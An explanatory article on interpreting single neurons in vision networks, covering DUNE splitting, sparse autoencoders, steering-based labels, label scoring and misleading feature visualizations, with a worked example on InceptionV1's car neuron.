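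| Units | Coherence | SIM@1 | Wins with judges | ImageNet accuracy | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.49 | 42.8% | 84.3% | 100% |
| DUNE parts | 64.85 | 34.09 | 66.9% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.92 | 31.80 | 57.0% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.56 | 33.01 | 55.8% | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.59 | 8.13 | 27.3% | 84.3% | 99.97% |
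| Semi-NMF | 51.18 | 25.67 | 78.1% | 78.3% | 57.2% |

DUNE improved on the original neurons by every measure of clarity without losing accuracy. The SAEs with the clearest directions lost one to three points of accuracy. The JumpReLU SAE lost almost none, but its directions were less coherent than the neurons it replaced. The judges preferred Semi-NMF, an older method that represents activations as sums of learned directions with non-negative weights. Semi-NMF left out more than 40% of the variance, which presumably made it easier to find clear units in the rest.

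DUNE leads the best SAE by a large margin on coherence but by only about one point on SIM@1, which is close to the variation between DUNE's own runs. A SIM@1 of 34 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.34, so one concept would explain about 12% of the variation in a typical unit's activation. The parts are much easier to label than the neurons, but the labels still leave out most of what the parts do.

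Splitting a neuron too finely also raises the coherence score, because separate parts for footballs and golf balls would score higher than a single neuron for balls. In one configuration, with about four parts per neuron, DUNE split 673 of the 768 neurons, or nearly nine in ten, but some of these may be multifaceted rather than polysemantic.

The control experiments support DUNE. Dividing each neuron's weights at random gave much worse scores on all three measures, so having more units doesn't by itself explain DUNE's results. Clustering the layer's activations instead of the contributions gave higher coherence but a much lower SIM@1. Bağcı and colleagues point out that the coherence score uses the same activations, which gives that method an advantage.

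The directions an SAE finds can also change from one training run to the next. DUNE's developers trained each kind of SAE three times on the same data from different random starting weights, then matched the directions across runs as closely as possible. The average similarity was 87% for the Archetypal SAE, which was designed to be stable, 78% for Matching Pursuit, 51% for Matryoshka and 13% for the standard kind. A car direction from one run of a standard SAE may therefore have no counterpart in the next. The standard SAE they trained reproduced less than half of the variance, so a better-trained one might be more stable.

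DUNE scored 92% on a similar measure. But it has no random starting weights, and all three runs used identical data, so the score mostly shows that the clustering is nearly deterministic. Using different photographs for each run would be a harder test, because DUNE learns its groups from the photographs and couldn't find a car part in a collection without cars.

### Removing an object from a description

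Bağcı and colleagues also tested whether their parts can control what a model does. They used LLaVA-OneVision, which describes images in words, on everyday photographs from the COCO collection. For each photograph, they chose an object the model had mentioned and asked it a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?" They estimated how much each part pushed the answer towards "yes", suppressed the parts that contributed most, and had the model describe the photograph again.

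The test covered 2,955 photograph-object pairs from 37 categories. For the original neurons and the best SAE, the table gives the setting that best balanced removing the object with keeping the other objects.

| Units suppressed | Descriptions without the object | Other objects still mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 55% | 41% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | about 53% | 60% |
| DUNE, parts with 80% of the push towards "yes" | 54% | 67% |
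| DUNE, all parts that push towards "yes" | 69% | 56% |

When about the same share of objects was removed, suppressing DUNE's parts damaged the rest of the description less. This is better evidence than the coherence scores that the division follows something the model uses. Suppression is still imprecise, since the strongest version in the table left the object in 31% of descriptions and lost 44% of the other content.

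SAEs also caused descriptions to omit objects even when nothing was suppressed. When the researchers replaced the activations with the Archetypal SAE's reconstruction, 9% of the new descriptions no longer mentioned the chosen object, and a fifth of the other objects disappeared. With DUNE, the figures were about 1% and 3%, nearly the same as for the unmodified model.

One example concerns a car on a rainy street. Suppressing the parts that supported "yes" removed the car, the windshield and the intersection from the description, but left the rain and a street sign for Washington. An intersection isn't part of a car, so these parts seem to represent something like "traffic scene" instead of "car". In another example, the model replaced a dog with a bird.

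The signal for an object is also spread over many parts. Setting to zero the parts with the top 20% of the push towards "yes" removed the object from only 11% of descriptions. DUNE splits each neuron independently, so several neurons can each have a part for cars, and Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy. Discarding parts that behave alike could remove it, but then the sums would no longer be exact. The parts are also active at most positions, often with negative values, as in the invented example. An SAE's list of active directions is much shorter and easier to read.

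### Cars in mixed4d

Neither strategy has recovered a car feature in mixed4d. Gorton studied earlier layers and made only preliminary runs on mixed4e and mixed5b. Bozoukov covered mixed4d, but he was studying branches and showed only a small selection of the layer's 8,448 directions, so a car direction could easily be among those not shown.

His training data should have contained enough cars. He took the ten strongest positions from each photograph, and about 1% of ImageNet's categories are cars, which gives roughly 120,000 positions from photographs of cars. A bigger concern is that the signal may be too weak. If cars activate the dog neurons only weakly, as Olah described, an SAE can leave this signal out with little increase in error, because omitting a signal a tenth as strong adds only a hundredth as much to the squared error. The SAE might use all 32 active directions for the wheels,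 windows and paintwork instead.

Splitting by inputs looks more promising for the dog neurons, because mixed4c apparently has a clean car neuron, 4c:447, that feeds into them. The car part of a dog neuron should get most of its weight from 4c:447, and the dog part should get little or none. However, DUNE currently handles only linear layers and 1×1 convolutions, and the three dog neurons use 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions.

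Weak signals are a problem for DUNE as well. Suppose researchers extended it to larger windows with the settings used for DINOv2. If 0.1% of positions contained a car, about 2,400 of the sampled positions would show one. DUNE discards groups with fewer than 1,000 members, so for it to detect the car, about two fifths of those positions would have to be among the neuron's strongest activations. PURE uses only the top 100 photographs, which would almost certainly show only dogs.

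Hamblin and colleagues' approach doesn't have this limitation, because a researcher can choose the photographs. The researcher could prune the network once to preserve a dog neuron's response to cars and once to preserve its response to dogs. If Olah and colleagues are right, the kernel from 4c:447 should be among the last removed from the car circuit and among the first removed from the dog circuit. If the car circuit still works without that kernel, the dog neuron gets its car signal from somewhere else.

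One layer later, splitting by inputs becomes harder because the inputs are mixed too. Take a neuron in mixed4e that adds up the three dog neurons from the earlier example, so it responds to every dog and to cars. DUNE would find four groups, one for each dog and one for cars. Each of the three inputs contributes 1 on average in one dog group and about 0.58 in the car group. If ρ is above 0.58, this difference is large enough for the three dog parts to get all the weight and the car part none. If ρ is lower, each dog part shares its weight equally with the car part, which then outputs 0.75 for a car but also 0.5 for any single dog, so it is still not a clean car detector.

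A researcher could try to solve this by splitting the mixed4e neuron according to an SAE's directions in mixed4d instead of mixed4d's neurons. If one of those directions stood for cars, its weight could go entirely to the car part. The parts would add up to the SAE's approximation of the original neuron, and any car signal the SAE left out would be missing from all of them.

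## What can be inferred from a label on one neuron

Nobody has yet isolated the car signal in mixed4d, so researchers study it mostly through labels on whole neurons. They use these labels to draw conclusions about photographs, layers, edits and connections, and a label can be good enough for one of these purposes but useless for another.

### "This neuron fired, so there is a car"

Inferring that an image contains a car because a neuron labelled "car" activated requires knowing what else activates that neuron. Much of the evidence for labels shows only that particular images activate it. If an optimized picture of a car activates a neuron, cars can activate it, but other things might too.

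Like precision, the probability that a photograph shows a car depends on how common cars are, but it also depends on how active the neuron is. Suppose 1% of photographs show a car, and an activation near the neuron's maximum is 1,000 times as likely in a photograph with a car as in one without. After such an activation, the odds of a car are 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. If a weak activation is only three times as likely with a car, the probability is about 3%.

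The presence of a car can be inferred from a neuron's strong activation if the neuron has high precision and the image is like those used to measure it. Concluding that there is no car because the neuron is inactive requires high recall instead.

### "No neuron is labelled 'car', so the layer doesn't represent cars"

A layer can carry information about cars even if none of its neurons is labelled "car". InceptionV1's mixed4d layer has no known car neuron, but any information about cars that reaches the model's output has to pass through it. A label can also be missing because the labelling method failed, for example because "car" wasn't on its list of concepts or the car signal was too weak to show up among a neuron's strongest activations.

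A layer would certainly contain no information about cars if adding a car to a photograph never changed the layer's activations. In practice, a researcher would train several readouts, including some with ReLUs, to detect cars from the whole layer. If none did better than chance on new photographs, the layer would probably contain little information about cars, though another readout might still find some.

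### "Removing this neuron removes cars and nothing else"

This holds only if the network has no other way of recognizing cars and nothing else depends on the neuron. A label doesn't establish either condition.

The earlier example with three dog neurons shows how badly a label can mislead. Someone who trusted the first neuron's label, "dog A", would expect setting that neuron to zero to remove dog A. It does, but it also reduces the car readout to zero, so the network no longer recognizes cars.

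Removing a neuron that responds only to cars may change very little if wheels and windows also reach the next layer through other channels. Only an ablation can show how much the model depends on the neuron, and it has to measure how much worse the model gets at recognising other categories as well as cars.

### "This weight connects wheels to cars"

This is a reasonable description of the weights from 4b:373 to 4c:447 if the first neuron detects only wheels and the second only cars. With mixed neurons, one weight has to serve every pair of meanings, which makes 25 possible connections in the case that Olah and colleagues describe, where each neuron has five meanings. (This has nothing to do with the 25 cells of a 5 by 5 window. Each cell has its own weight, and each of those weights has 25 pairs of meanings behind it.)

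Suppose a neuron that responds to wheels and dog noses feeds into one that responds to cars and cats. The single weight between them should be positive because wheels are evidence for cars, but negative because dog noses are evidence against cats. If the two pairs matter equally, the weight may end up near zero after training, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that wheels have nothing to do with cars. If the link between wheels and cars matters more, the weight is positive, and dog noses excite a neuron for cats unless some other input cancels the effect.

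A connection is easier to interpret on particular photographs, where multiplying the weight by the earlier neuron's activation gives that neuron's contribution. Bağcı and colleagues use these contributions to split mixed neurons. If the contribution is large on photographs of cars with visible wheels and disappears when someone edits the wheels out, the connection carries evidence about wheels in those photographs. This claim is narrower than "this weight connects wheels to cars", but it can be true of a mixed neuron.

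### Labels written by language models

Labelling neurons by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes several approaches. MILAN uses a small network trained to describe the images that activate a neuron most. Describe-and-Dissect uses existing language models for this. MAIA gives a language model tools to generate or edit images before it chooses a description. It could, for example, remove the wheels from an image of a car and measure how the activation changes.

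If a neuron's "car" label is based only on its strongest activations, then a strong activation is evidence of a car in the image. The label isn't enough to infer what weak activations mean or what removing the neuron would do.

Some methods give one neuron several descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026), which deals with neurons in language models, treats a neuron's most activating texts as a mixture of groups and looks for the best description of each:

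E*ₖ = the description E with the highest Score(E, Dₖ)

Dₖ is the kth group, and the score measures how well the description predicts the neuron's activation on texts not used to write it. The formula takes the groups as given, so high scores don't show that the split was necessary. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) also allows a set of descriptions for each neuron, and its definition permits an empty set. This is sensible, since a method that must produce a label will produce some bad ones.

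Neither approach would be likely to find the car signal in a mixed4d dog neuron if it looked only at strong activations. Clustered Compositional Explanations, another method in the survey, is better suited to this because it divides the neuron's activation range into five parts and labels each separately. A neuron could then be "dog" at the top of its range and "dog or car" further down. Linear Explanations describe a neuron as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. For the dog neurons that Olah described, something like "10 × dog + 1 × car" would be a more accurate label than "dog".

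### Scoring a label on all the images

The usual way to check a label is to show people a neuron's top images and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why this is too easy. Their example is a neuron that responds to dogs and cats, tested on six pictures of animals, three of which show pets. The label "animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, so it gets a perfect score, the same as the correct label "pet". IoU separates them: "pet" scores 1 and "animal" scores 0.5. (The paper calls the share of activating images that fit the label "recall", because it treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. Here that share is precision.)

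One study tested 18 measures of how well a label describes a neuron. Each test made a correct label too narrow or too broad and checked whether the score fell. To make the label too narrow, the study deleted a random half of the concept's annotations in the data. Five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. The difference between the neuron's average activation with and without the concept did not pass both.

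A label that misses half the cars can score almost as well as the right one when the score is the difference between a neuron's average activation on photographs with the label and on those without it. Suppose 500 of 50,000 photographs show cars, and the neuron's average activation is 5 for those and 0.1 for the rest, a difference of 4.9. If half of the cars lose their label, the difference is still about 4.88, because 250 cars hardly affect the average of the 49,750 photographs without the label. The selectivity index CCMAS compares the same two averages, so it has the same weakness.

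Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that checking one label on one neuron against all the images would cost about $600, with three crowdsourced raters per image. Raters in their study were wrong about 13% of the time. If 500 of 50,000 photographs showed cars, a typical rater would correctly mark 435 of them and wrongly mark 6,435 photographs without cars.

The researchers cut the study's total cost from an estimated $108,000 to $720 in two ways. They mostly showed raters images where the neuron was active and an automatic model predicted the concept, then reweighted the results to correct for this selection. They also combined the ratings using Bayes' rule. If 1% of images contain cars and each rater has a 13% error rate, an image that two of three raters label "car" has only about a 6% chance of containing one, though a majority vote would count it as a car. If all three raters label it "car",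 the chance is 75%.

Linear Explanations did best overall on the two vision models in the study, ahead of recent methods that use language models. The study scored labels by their correlation with activations over all images, which presumably favours labels with numerical weights. Correlation is a fair standard for inferring an image's contents from an activation, but it doesn't show how the network uses the neuron.

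### Activating a feature artificially

A method published in March 2026 labels a feature by its effects. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, worked with Gemma 3 and InternVL3. In both models, a vision encoder turns an image into lists of activations, which a language model then uses to answer questions about it. The researchers trained SAEs with 8,192 directions on the encoders. To label a direction d, they gave the model a blank white image and changed the activations h at every position:

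h ← h + αd

The number α sets the strength of the added direction. The language model was then asked what it saw. If it describes a car when the image is blank, that direction caused the description.

They compared this with showing the model the direction's five most activating images, and with doing both at once. To test the labels, they had an image generator draw each one and measured how strongly the drawings activated the direction. They also measured the overlap between the area where the direction was active and the area that matched the label. These are the results for a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder, when heatmaps on the top images showed where the direction was active:

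| Source of the label | Overlap (IoU) | Drawing beats a random photograph | Average activation on drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 0.211 | 67.5% | 0.324 |
| Top images | 0.198 | 79.1% | 0.364 |
| Both | 0.203 | 83.8% | 0.505 |

Steering alone was clearly worse than top images on one of the two tests with drawings and slightly worse on the other. Adding steering to the top images helped a lot. Random directions gave much worse labels, so the language model wasn't just inventing plausible descriptions. Larger language models wrote better labels.

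Steering's main advantage is that it avoids confusing a feature with its surroundings. For one direction, the top images led to a label about a bird on a branch, while steering led to a description of thin branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 directions on which the two methods' overlap scores differed most. In 125 of them, top images with heatmaps gave a label about an animal where steering gave a description of a background. Blacking out the inactive parts of the images reduced this to 23, so much of the problem can be fixed without steering. Because the 300 directions were extreme cases, these figures don't show how common the mistake is in general.

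Steering partly supports the inference that removing a direction would stop the model from reporting cars. If adding the direction makes the model report a car, later layers treat it as a sign of a car. But the model may still report cars without it, because other directions can carry the same information. Steering also doesn't show that the direction is active only when a car is present.

A missing label also doesn't show that a model lacks a feature. Earlier work had identified features for depth and perspective as unique to the model DINOv2. Ferrando and colleagues searched their own labels and found directions in Gemma 3's encoder that seem to represent both. They call this evidence anecdotal, but it shows how easily a better search can overturn a claim that a model lacks a feature. Their labels are also incomplete, since only about 5,000 of 7,690 directions passed fairly modest minimum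 scores, even with the best of the three labels for each direction.

These labels are all for SAE directions, but the procedure could also be applied to a single neuron, since a neuron is a direction too. InceptionV1 has no language model attached, so a researcher could instead increase the activation of neuron 4c:447 on a blank image and check whether the score for "sports car" goes up.

### When optimized pictures mislead

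Feature visualization is part of the evidence for the label on 4c:447. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who can modify a network can make these pictures show almost anything. In one experiment, they built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose optimized picture shows a doughnut. It relies on a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images produced by the optimizer. In simplified form, with a doughnut detector D, a feather detector F and a large constant k, the unit computes

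A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During optimization, E is 0 and A equals D. The researchers made this change to every output neuron of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made optimization produce nearly the same picture for all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50, without changing that network's accuracy.

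This matters to an auditor who doesn't trust the network's developer, but it is no reason to suspect the car neuron, since nobody tampered with InceptionV1 to disguise it. In a more relevant experiment on the unmodified network, Geirhos and colleagues compared the hidden activations produced by photographs of a category with those produced by the optimized picture for that category. In the first two thirds of the layers, the picture's activations resembled those of its own category's photographs about as little as the activations of photographs from unrelated categories did. The picture therefore activates the output neuron largely by a different route than real photographs do. The experiment covered only output neurons, so the picture for 4c:447, which has fewer layers to pass through, might be processed more like real photographs.

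Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which images activate a unit most and least doesn't guarantee useful predictions about any other image, even if the unit is known to be part of a neural network. The same picture can most strongly activate a neuron that responds only to cars and one that also responds to cats at 90% of its maximum. The proof concerns the worst case, and researchers who also look at photographs that moderately activate a unit have more evidence. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the most activating pictures to form ideas about a network and other evidence to confirm them.

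Later methods try to produce more natural pictures. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph instead of noise and penalizes changes to the activations in an early layer. For output neurons, the resulting images took a path through the network similar to that of real photographs. The penalty partly ensures this, but it is still an improvement on ordinary feature visualization, which failed the same test. The method can also mislead people. When the researchers used it to strengthen "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, parts of the iguana came to look like a bus, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. They therefore recommend showing the changes only where the original image contributed to the activation.

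*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real images, instead of maximizing the chosen neuron's activation. It gives more weight to the activations that matter for that neuron. The resulting pictures are easier to understand, including those for vision transformers, but the researchers acknowledge that every method they tried has trouble with complex spatial arrangements. This is a serious limitation for a neuron that seems to detect windows above wheels. The method matches the values in each channel without regard to their positions, so it does little directly to make the picture show the windows above the wheels. For a hidden neuron, the real images are also the ones that activate it most, so a second feature that activates it only weakly would be missing from the picture.

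### Why single neurons are still worth reading

Single neurons still have some practical advantages over learned directions. Studying one requires only the network and some images. A sparse autoencoder has to be trained, it reconstructs the network's activations imperfectly, and another training run may produce different directions. Anyone with the same copy of InceptionV1 can check a claim about 4c:447 by examining the same neuron.

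Some neurons seem to respond to a single feature, or nearly so. The curve detectors in mixed3b are the best example. Randomly rotating a layer also destroys most of its matches with human concepts. It would be wasteful to train an SAE to find a curve detector that already exists as a single neuron.

The weights between neurons are exact. If a weight is 0.5 and the earlier neuron's activation is 2, setting the weight to zero lowers the later neuron's sum by exactly 1, apart from any complications from a bottleneck. Olah and colleagues argue that for small enough circuits, claims about behaviour become a matter of mathematical reasoning. Having exact weights is an advantage over an explanation that relies on an approximate reconstruction, but the labels "wheel" and "car" on the two neurons are not exact.

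Reading neurons is therefore a good way to start, especially in early layers. Someone who finds a promising neuron can test it before deciding whether a more complicated method is needed.

### Checking a "car" label

Suppose a researcher tests the label "car" on a neuron like 4c:447, using 50,000 photographs that played no part in choosing the label. All the results in this example are invented. Of the photographs, 500 show cars and another 500 show buses, vans or trucks. The researcher sorts the photographs by the neuron's peak activation, as a share of its maximum.

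| Peak activation | Cars | Other road vehicles | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 190 | 8 | 2 |
| 20 to 50% | 220 | 120 | 60 |
| 5 to 20% | 60 | 140 | 1,800 |
| Below 5% | 30 | 232 | 47,138 |

"Car" is a better label for this neuron than "road vehicle", but it needs a qualification. With a threshold at 20%, the IoU is 0.59 for "car" and 0.51 for "road vehicle", because the neuron misses most of the buses, vans and trucks. The photographs in the top row alone would slightly favour "road vehicle", since 95% of them show cars and 99% show road vehicles.

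Weak activations need to be examined separately, because only 3% of the photographs with activations between 5 and 20% show cars. The researcher sorts the 1,800 unrelated photographs by content without seeing their activations. About 40% show buildings with rows of windows, far more than in the whole collection. Dogs appear in 12%, the same share as in the whole collection, so there is no sign that the neuron also responds to dogs. The neuron barely activates when the researcher turns photographs of cars upside down.

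On photographs of cars, the window, body and wheel detectors supply 70% of the neuron's positive input. Setting their weights to zero lowers its average response to cars by 85%. Setting the weights of three other inputs to zero, where those weights are similarly large, lowers it by 10%. The windows-above-wheels account therefore explains most of the neuron's response to cars.

To test the neuron's outputs, the researcher sets it to zero on photographs of cars and looks for changes in the next layer. Twelve channels become clearly less active, and seven of them are labelled "dog". The car signal therefore reaches these seven channels, and their labels need revising.

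Finally, the researcher measures how this ablation changes the network's answers. Accuracy on the car categories falls from 70% to 61%, and on other road vehicles from 70% to 68%. Accuracy on other categories changes no more than it does when the researcher removes comparable neurons. The network uses the neuron to recognize cars, but can still recognize most cars without it.

These results would justify a label such as "Responds most strongly to upright cars in ImageNet photographs, less often to other road vehicles, and weakly to rows of windows. Helps the model recognize cars, but the model can recognize most of them without it." In a circuit diagram, "car" would do as shorthand. For the real 4c:447, the published evidence supports only a more tentative label, such as "Probably a car detector, with inputs consistent with windows above wheels. What activates it weakly and what happens when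 it is removed are unknown."
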